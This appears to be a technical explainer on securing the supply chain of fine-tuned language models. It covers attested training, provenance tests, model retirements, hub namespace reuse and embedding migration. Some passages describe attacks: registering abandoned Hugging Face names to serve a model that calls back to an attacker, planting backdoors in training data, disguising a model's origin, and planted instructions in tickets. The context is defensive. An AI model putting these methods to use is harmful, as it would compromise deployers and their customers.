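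*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs prototype that uses such an environment for training records. A program running beside the training job computes digests of all its inputs and outputs. At the end of each stage, the program signs a record with a key created inside the protected environment. Each record includes the digests of earlier records, so a verifier can trace a fine-tuned model back through its training and data preparation. The records go into a public log built on Sigstore's Rekor.

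The researchers tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results. They considered dishonest platform operators, model hubs and model producers, but not physical attacks on the hardware or side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. The most important gap is that Atlas does not attest what happens on graphics processors, where most training of large models takes place. Intel's TDX technology protects the main processor, and Atlas protects data moving between it and the graphics processor.

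*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap by combining TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode. The signed evidence covers both. If the operator attaches an unprotected graphics processor instead, its evidence will be missing.

Their system also handles datasets too large for protected memory. These stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could swap records during training, after the system has computed a digest of the approved ones. The system therefore hashes each record, together with its position in the dataset, when the training program reads it, and multiplies the resulting numbers modulo a large prime. Order does not affect the product, so training can read the records in random order. But if the program requests record 7 and the disk returns record 12, the product will be wrong.

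For three language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, these measurements took up at most 2.3% of the time needed for fine-tuning. Quantising the largest model took 813 seconds instead of 774. The measurements slow quick operations on large datasets much more. Preparing a sample of book text stored on disk took 379 seconds instead of 236, about 60% longer. The baseline machine already used TDX, so these comparisons exclude the overhead of TDX itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a separate study that put the overhead of protected hardware below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

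The support company could use this approach on its own servers or ask a cloud provider for it. It would protect the adapter from a dishonest machine operator, but the company would still need the five-step comparison to catch its own engineer submitting the wrong dataset.

### What customers of hosted services can check

Many companies fine-tune through a provider such as OpenAI. They upload examples, choose settings and use the resulting model through the provider's interface, but they do not receive its parameters. The support company could keep a digest of its upload and a copy of the settings, but it could not compute a digest of the model or see which base model and data the provider used. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such customers cannot independently verify that a provider carried out the agreed training.

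Customers can do a limited check from outside the pipeline. Jin and colleagues cite a method in which the customer hides a harmless backdoor in the training examples and later tests whether the model responds to it. If it doesn't, the provider probably never fine-tuned the model. The test would not detect a provider that trained on the customer's data and also added its own.

The AFTune prototype needs the provider's cooperation. The provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. It saves the numbers entering and leaving each block and sends their digests to the customer. After training, the customer chooses blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment at the provider recomputes them. It reports whether the results agree, so the customer never sees the model's parameters.

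If the provider has tampered with *k* blocks and the customer checks a fraction *π* of all blocks, the chance of catching the provider is approximately 1 − (1 − *π*)^*k*. Skipping half the training steps affects many blocks, and in the researchers' calculations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, checking 5% of the blocks would reveal it 99.3% of the time. If the provider replaced 10% of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks would reveal it only 36% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks where data enter the model would reveal it 98% of the time. A small change to the parameters at a single step is the hardest to detect because it can affect just one block. In that case, a customer who checked half the blocks would have only an even chance of finding it.

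AFTune has to tolerate small rounding differences between processors. Donaghy and colleagues object to approximate checks because a backdoor may require only a few changed examples. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the parameter changes needed for a successful attack were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences within a block. But when they checked a model's answers instead of its training, the rounding differences in the common bfloat16 number format were large enough to hide an attack. They recommend the more precise float32 format for checking answers. Exact reproduction gives stronger evidence, but the block method works with ordinary training software.

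*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that a trainer can use to convince outsiders of claims about how it trained a model, such as that it did not train on the questions of a public test. At every training step, software on the trainer's machine records a short fingerprint of the parameters and a digest of the data in a signed chain. The software also replays occasional steps. The practical version relies on an obfuscated program and assumes that the trainer cannot read or alter it. This is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine.

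| Prototype | Largest language model tested | Extra training time | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | models based on Gemma 2B and MiniCPM 2B | under 8% in preliminary tests | Intel's hardware and an unattested graphics processor |
| PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | up to 2.3% for fine-tuning and 5.6% for training the much smaller GPT-2, not counting TDX | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware |
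| AFTune, by Jin and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 11% to 36% | the provider's trusted execution environment |
| Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | up to 19% | an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine |

The percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. AFTune also needs between 131 and 201 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples with the Llama model.

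Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for trusted hardware. They let a provider prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using them for fine-tuning. The main obstacle is the amount of computation they require. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model calculated a single token correctly.

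### Testing whether one model descends from another

Training records are often missing, and most models on Hugging Face do not name a base model. If an engineer finds an undocumented merged model on the company's server, comparing parameters can help identify its base model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models are related by comparing the order of their hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. The order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. It depends on the random numbers that training starts from, and fine-tuning normally preserves it. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. Paired units tend to be in the same position if the models are related, whereas their positions look random if the models are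 unrelated.

The test then calculates how likely unrelated models would be to show at least this much agreement. The researchers applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. For each of the 69 related pairs, the probability was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. These pairs included a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. For unrelated pairs, the calculated probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 5% would wrongly flag about 7 of the 141 unrelated pairs. Even a far stricter threshold would have caught every related pair.

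Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a second version of the test that handles this. It pairs the units twice, using two sets of parameters that must be shuffled together for the model to keep working, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version also separated all the related and unrelated pairs of models, and still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It lacks the simpler test's mathematical guarantee, and a cleverer disguise might defeat it.

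*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that is easier to use. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of about 15 gigabytes and compares that portion with stored fingerprints of well-known base models. In a test on 15 models, it identified all 13 parents that were among the candidates and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with other models. The sample is small, so a tool that identified only 80% of parents would still find all 13 in about one of every 18 such tests.

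Heavily altered models may be harder to recognise. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with three known descendants, which scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 on its measure of similarity. Seven unrelated models of the same design scored below 0.00005, so even the lowest-scoring descendant stood out. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that earlier parameter-based methods can fail to tell models apart in many situations.

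When only a provider's interface is available, a tester can compare the models' answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends short random prompts to a suspected parent model and its suspected descendant, then counts how often they produce the same next token. The test reports a relationship if the descendant agrees significantly more often with the suspected parent than with any of several unrelated models. More than 90% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found about 80% of those that existed. The researchers did not test it against providers who deliberately disguise a model. The support company could use such a test to check whether a hosted model came from the promised base model, if it could also query that base model.

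Descent is much weaker evidence than a training record. A poisoned copy of the right base model still descends from it, and none of these tests identifies the tickets used for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if its developers trained it from new random weights on another model's answers, so their test does not detect that kind of copying. Most of the tests require access to the suspected parent. If the publisher has withdrawn it, the company needs its own copy, or a tool such as modelDNA that already has the parent's fingerprint.

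## When a base model or embedding model is withdrawn

Training records and tests of descent both refer to a base model, and the support company cannot assume that the base will stay available. A provider can retire a hosted model, meaning it stops serving requests for that model. A publisher can remove a model from a public hub by deleting or renaming its files. Inference library developers can also drop support for an old model, so that only old versions of the library load it.

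These events create different security problems. Retirement makes the company switch to a model it may not have tested. Removal can let a stranger supply files under a name the company trusts. If a library drops support for the model, the company may have to keep a server on an older version of the library with known flaws.

### Notice periods and silent replacements

The support company depends on the provider's retirement schedule whenever LiteLLM routes requests to a commercial model. Providers usually deprecate a model before they retire it, meaning they announce its retirement while it still works.

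OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding. Previews may get only two weeks. It can shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice, half the minimum for generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason in its list of shutdowns.

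Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. Recent notices have been close to that minimum. The notice for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2026 was exactly 60 days, while the notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 was more than six months. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, usually about a year after release. These dates are more useful for planning than an email two months before retirement, which customers who use Claude through a cloud platform cannot rely on receiving.

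Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error. Google often redirects requests for its retired models to another model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that since 1 December 2026 requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash and been billed at the Flash model's price. Google announced this change on 2 November, after telling customers in September that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice.

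Newer models have had even less time. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, and on 1 December Google announced that requests for it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August and announced its deprecation and the rerouting together in its release notes on 8 October.

Rerouting avoids an outage but removes the warning an outage would give. Suppose the company has checked that instructions planted in a support ticket do not make Gemini 2.5 Pro reveal other customers' data. That test does not cover Gemini 3.8 Flash, which now receives the same requests under the old name. The application may also break in small ways because the newer model validates function calls differently and no longer accepts some settings. For a security-sensitive task, an error is probably safer than rerouting, if the company has a tested fallback.

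The end date can also depend on where the company buys access. Amazon and Google each set their own dates for the Claude models they offer through Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service. A customer posting on Google's forum, under the title *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, asked why that model had an October 2026 retirement date on Google Cloud but no shutdown date in the Gemini API. An inventory therefore has to record the provider as well as the model's name.

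### Fine-tuned models that end with their base

Customers who fine-tune a model through a provider can't copy its parameters before it is shut down. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as its base model. Customers keep their training examples and can fine-tune again if the provider offers a suitable successor.

OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. It has restricted the service to existing customers since May 2026, and they will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are withdrawn. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until their base models are withdrawn.

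The recommended replacement was sometimes unsuitable. An April 2026 answer on OpenAI's forum, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), concerned fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, which were due to shut down on 23 October. Customers could not fine-tune the suggested substitute, GPT-5 nano. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-5 nano to shut down on 11 December, so a customer who followed the advice and waited until October to switch would have had to move again seven weeks later.

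Microsoft's cloud platform, Foundry, retires training and use separately, and puts fine-tuned models on a different retirement schedule from their base models. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned deployments running until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI. But companies had to become fine-tuning customers on Foundry by 31 March 2026, more than six months before OpenAI announced its January 2027 shutdown.

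On Google Cloud, a tuned model appears to share its base's end date. Cristobal, in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, reported that a tuned model was due to expire on 5 February 2026, the day its base was to be discontinued. Google Cloud later listed 1 June as the end date for that base. It also blocks new tuning one month before a model retires. Some successors can be tuned. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026.

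| Provider | Notice before the end of service | Customers' fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | at least 6 months, 3 months for variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | close with the base |
| Anthropic | at least 60 days | not covered by the published policy |
| Google | from none to about four weeks in the reroutings described above | on Google Cloud, at least one expired with its base |
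| Microsoft Foundry | dates set for each model | separate schedule |

A provider can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats this commitment for that model, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. The preserved weights may help future research, but customers cannot use them to keep a product running.

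### Abandoned names on a model hub

On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name, and programs usually download a model by that address. If the owner deletes the account, someone else can register its name.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They looked for models that cloud platforms still offered although the original Hugging Face account no longer existed. They then registered an abandoned account name, created a model under the old model name and added code that opened a connection back to their own server.

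Google's Vertex AI still marked such models as verified for deployment. When the researchers deployed theirs, they gained access to the container that ran it, which had limited rights within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the deployed endpoint's permissions and, through them, initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests.

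They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, and thousands of public GitHub projects that referred to names anyone could register. Some of those projects may no longer be in use, and the count does not measure how many models have disappeared from Hugging Face or how many fine-tuned models have lost their base. The tests prove that the attack works, but they are not evidence that criminals have used it.

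Moving a model to a new account is more dangerous than deleting it. After a deletion, programs that request the old address get a "not found" error, so their users notice the problem. After a move, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account, the redirect works until someone registers the account name and uploads a model at the old address. Programs that request that address then get the new owner's files, without an outage to warn their users.

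Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose original owner has disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. An attacker who registered a name within hours of it becoming available might still escape detection, because the scan looks for missing owners. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no change by either. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

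Hugging Face could remove most of the danger by never reissuing an account name that had hosted public models. Some new users wouldn't get the name they wanted, but that seems a minor drawback. Until a hub adopts this rule, its users have to guard against reused names themselves.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a model to an exact commit. A stranger's new repository would not contain the old commit, so the download would fail instead of delivering different files. However, pinning has gaps in vLLM's loading code and for models whose Python code is in a second repository. Using a reviewed copy on the company's own storage avoids the hub and keeps the assistant running after a deletion.

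### An old model on an old library

A local copy of a model is useful only with software that can load it. Developers often rewrite inference libraries, and each time someone has to adapt the code for every supported model. Dropping a model that few people use saves work.

If vLLM 0.21 were the last version to support the company's base model, the company would lack the fixes released in later versions, including those for the access-key bypass (0.22.0) and the returning memory leak (0.23.1rc0). A scanner would correctly report both flaws, but the upgrade it recommended would stop the assistant from working.

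The company could copy individual fixes into its old version. This is manageable when a fix changes a few lines, but vLLM's developers considered one fix too invasive for their old V0 engine and did not make it. A company with fewer specialists is unlikely to do better. The company could also pay a supplier that maintains older versions, or move the model to another library after checking that its answers stay the same.

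While it looks for a permanent solution, the company can put the old server on an isolated network, give it no cloud credentials and let only the gateway reach it. The application can download customers' images itself, so the server needs no internet access. These measures also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has reported yet. They offer little protection against a malformed request that the gateway passes on, so the company still has to plan for a successor.

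The same conflict affects old training environments. The company may keep a container for years so it can repeat a fine-tuning run, and its libraries will accumulate known flaws. The company should start such a container only on a machine without access to other systems.

### What a recorded digest still proves

The training record for the company's adapter contains the digest of the base model. Withdrawing the base model does not change that record or its signature, but an auditor can no longer download the model's files to confirm that the digest matches the published model or to repeat part of the training.

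If the company kept a copy, the auditor can compute its digest and compare it with the record. A match shows that the copy is the model the company recorded, but not that the publisher released it, because the company could have altered the base before training and recorded the altered version. To confirm that the publisher released it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company, such as the publisher's signature or a digest that another organisation recorded independently.

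A useful copy of the model should include the parameters, the configuration, the tokenizer files, any Python code from other repositories, the licence, and the publisher's signature if there is one. Users can still check a Sigstore signature after the model page has gone.

A digest also helps a company that failed to make a copy. People often re-upload popular models under their own accounts. If every file in an upload matches the recorded digests, the company has recovered the original and doesn't need to trust the uploader. This does not work with a quantised copy.

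A company that uses a hosted model never has a digest of it. After the model is retired, the company can show which model name it requested and which answers it received, but it cannot test the model again. If customers later complain about those answers, the company's own logs are the main evidence left.

### Why no recall reaches derived models

A publisher that discovers a backdoor in its base model can delete the files or replace them with repaired ones, but neither step affects models that others have already made from it. Every fine-tuned, merged or quantised copy contains parameters derived from the faulty ones, in files that belong to other people and may be on private servers.

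A recall would need a list of those copies and a way to contact their users. Hugging Face's base-model labels are too incomplete to provide that list, fine-tuning changes a model's digest, and GitHub's alerts don't cover model hubs. Tests that compare parameters can identify descendants, but someone would have to run them on every candidate, and outsiders can't run them on a company's private models.

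Software packages are easier to recall than models because most users install them from a registry that can quarantine a release, and users' package lists name the component. A merged model has no list of its source models unless its maker wrote one.

Deleting a model can make an investigation harder. If the page disappears without explanation, users cannot tell whether the publisher found a backdoor, lost a licence dispute or tidied up its account. They also lose the original to compare their own copies with. A publisher that withdraws a model for security reasons should therefore leave a notice at the old address with the digests of the affected files, even if it blocks the download.

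A provider of hosted fine-tuning stores the base model and every model derived from it, so it knows which customers to inform and can shut down every copy at once. Customers may not appreciate this advantage. The rule of withdrawing fine-tuned models along with their base would work as a recall. A company that uses open weights keeps control of its model, but has to find and shut down affected models itself, using training records that link each adapter to its base.

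If the company switches to a repaired base, training a new adapter is safer than reusing the old one. The old adapter was trained to adjust the original base and may work badly with the repaired one. It may also retain some of the faulty behaviour if its training reinforced it.

### Replacing an embedding model

Withdrawing an embedding model causes a further problem because the database still holds vectors that the model produced. Each model arranges texts differently, so vectors from one model can't be meaningfully compared with vectors from another. Suppose the old model produced only two numbers for each text, and placed texts about exports near (1, 0) and texts about invoices near (0, 1), while its successor did the reverse. The successor would place a question about a failed export near (0, 1), and Milvus would compare that with the old vectors and return passages about invoices.

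Real models produce lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers and differ in more complicated ways, but the result is similarly useless. If the two models' lists have different lengths, the database rejects the query. If the lengths match, the database returns wrong passages without an error, and the language model may write a fluent answer from them.

When a provider retires a hosted embedding model, the search therefore stops working. The company still has all its stored vectors but cannot convert a new question into a comparable vector. After Google shut down text-embedding-004 in the Gemini API on 14 January 2026, developers in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* described calls that suddenly failed.

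Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* gave the January 2026 shutdown date for text-embedding-004 in summer 2025, so companies using the model could have known. The API's release notes announced the date only on 3 December 2025, six weeks ahead. Google Cloud listed the same model with a retirement date of 1 April 2027. A company caught unprepared in January might have restored its search by calling the model there, after checking that a few known texts still produced the stored vectors.

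Some replacement models are compatible with existing embeddings. In November 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2, and told customers that the two share an embedding space, so nobody needed to reindex their texts. Rerouting to an incompatible model would have been much worse than returning an error, because searches would have kept returning results with no sign that they were wrong.

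In other cases the company has to compute all its vectors again. Suppose its database holds 50 million passages of 500 tokens each:

- The text to process is 50 million × 500 = 25 billion tokens.
- With 1,536 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, one set of vectors takes 50 million × 1,536 × 4 bytes, or about 307 gigabytes.
- The old and new sets together take about 614 gigabytes, before the passages themselves and the structures that speed up searches.

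The Decoder's *Google's gemini-embedding-001 text embedding model is now broadly available* gives a launch price of $0.15 per million tokens. At this price, embedding 25 billion tokens would cost $3,750. Prices change, but even at double the rate, the bill would be small compared with the cost of the engineers' time.

Time is a more serious limit. At one million tokens a minute, the job would take a little over 17 days. That fits within 60 days' notice unless the company spends most of that time choosing a successor. Ten times that rate would cut the job to under two days, so the company should ask about its rate limit in advance.

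The company also needs the original text, because it cannot rebuild its index from vectors alone. The manuals and tickets are a safer source than the passages in Milvus, which an intruder may have changed.

A company that runs an open-weight embedding model on its own server avoids a forced change of model. If the publisher deletes the model, the company can keep using its copy as long as safe software can still load it. Companies should also check a shutdown notice for corrections before they start the large job of changing models. A 2026 OpenAI notice, reproduced on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, includes the correction that text-embedding-3-small "is not being deprecated".

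### From the inventory to the old index

The support company can prepare for all these events with one procedure. The first three steps are best done during normal operation, because they may be impossible once a model is no longer available.

1. List every language and embedding model in use, with its provider, exact version, end date and the adapters or indexes that depend on it. OpenAI's interface can return a shutdown date for each model, and Anthropic's usage export shows which access key calls which model. For models from a hub, engineers also have to search the code for names, including default settings, examples and comments. The gateway's configuration is a good place to start, but it will miss a script that calls a provider directly.

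2. Copy each open-weight model to storage that the company controls, with its code, licence and signature. Scan the files first and check that the licence allows the intended use. Keep the training tickets and original manuals too, since they are all that the company can carry over from a hosted model.

3. Record the digest of every file and have vLLM load the model from the local copy only after the digests match. Block the server's access to the hub, so that a forgotten reference causes an error instead of a download.

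4. Test the successor on real questions before any traffic moves. OpenAI recommends comparing answers, delay and cost. The company should add its security tests, such as passages with planted instructions, and try every request setting that the application uses. Anthropic's newest interface version, for example, returns an error for the "temperature" setting, which controls how random an answer is. For an embedding model, engineers can take 200 past questions with known correct passages and count how often each model finds the right one among its first five results. They should read the questions on which only the old model succeeds, since an improved average can hide a failure on one product.

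5. Train a new adapter on the successor. The old file will usually not even fit, because the new model has layers of different sizes. Remove tickets that customers have asked the company to erase, and review those added since the last run. If the successor does not support fine-tuning, the company may have to change providers or put more of its instructions and examples into the prompt.

6. Produce a new attestation with the digests of the new base, dataset, code and adapter, and update the approved values that the deployment check uses. Otherwise the check will either block the new adapter or continue to accept the old one. Keep the old record for as long as someone may need to investigate an answer from the old model.

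7. Build the new index beside the old one and write new passages to both during the change. Send a small share of questions to the new index first, converted with the new embedding model, then move the rest. Keep the old index for a fixed period in case the company has to go back, which works only while the old embedding model is still available. Then delete the index, its backups and any access keys that only the old system used. A forgotten index still contains customers' tickets, and nobody will be applying erasure requests or security updates to it.
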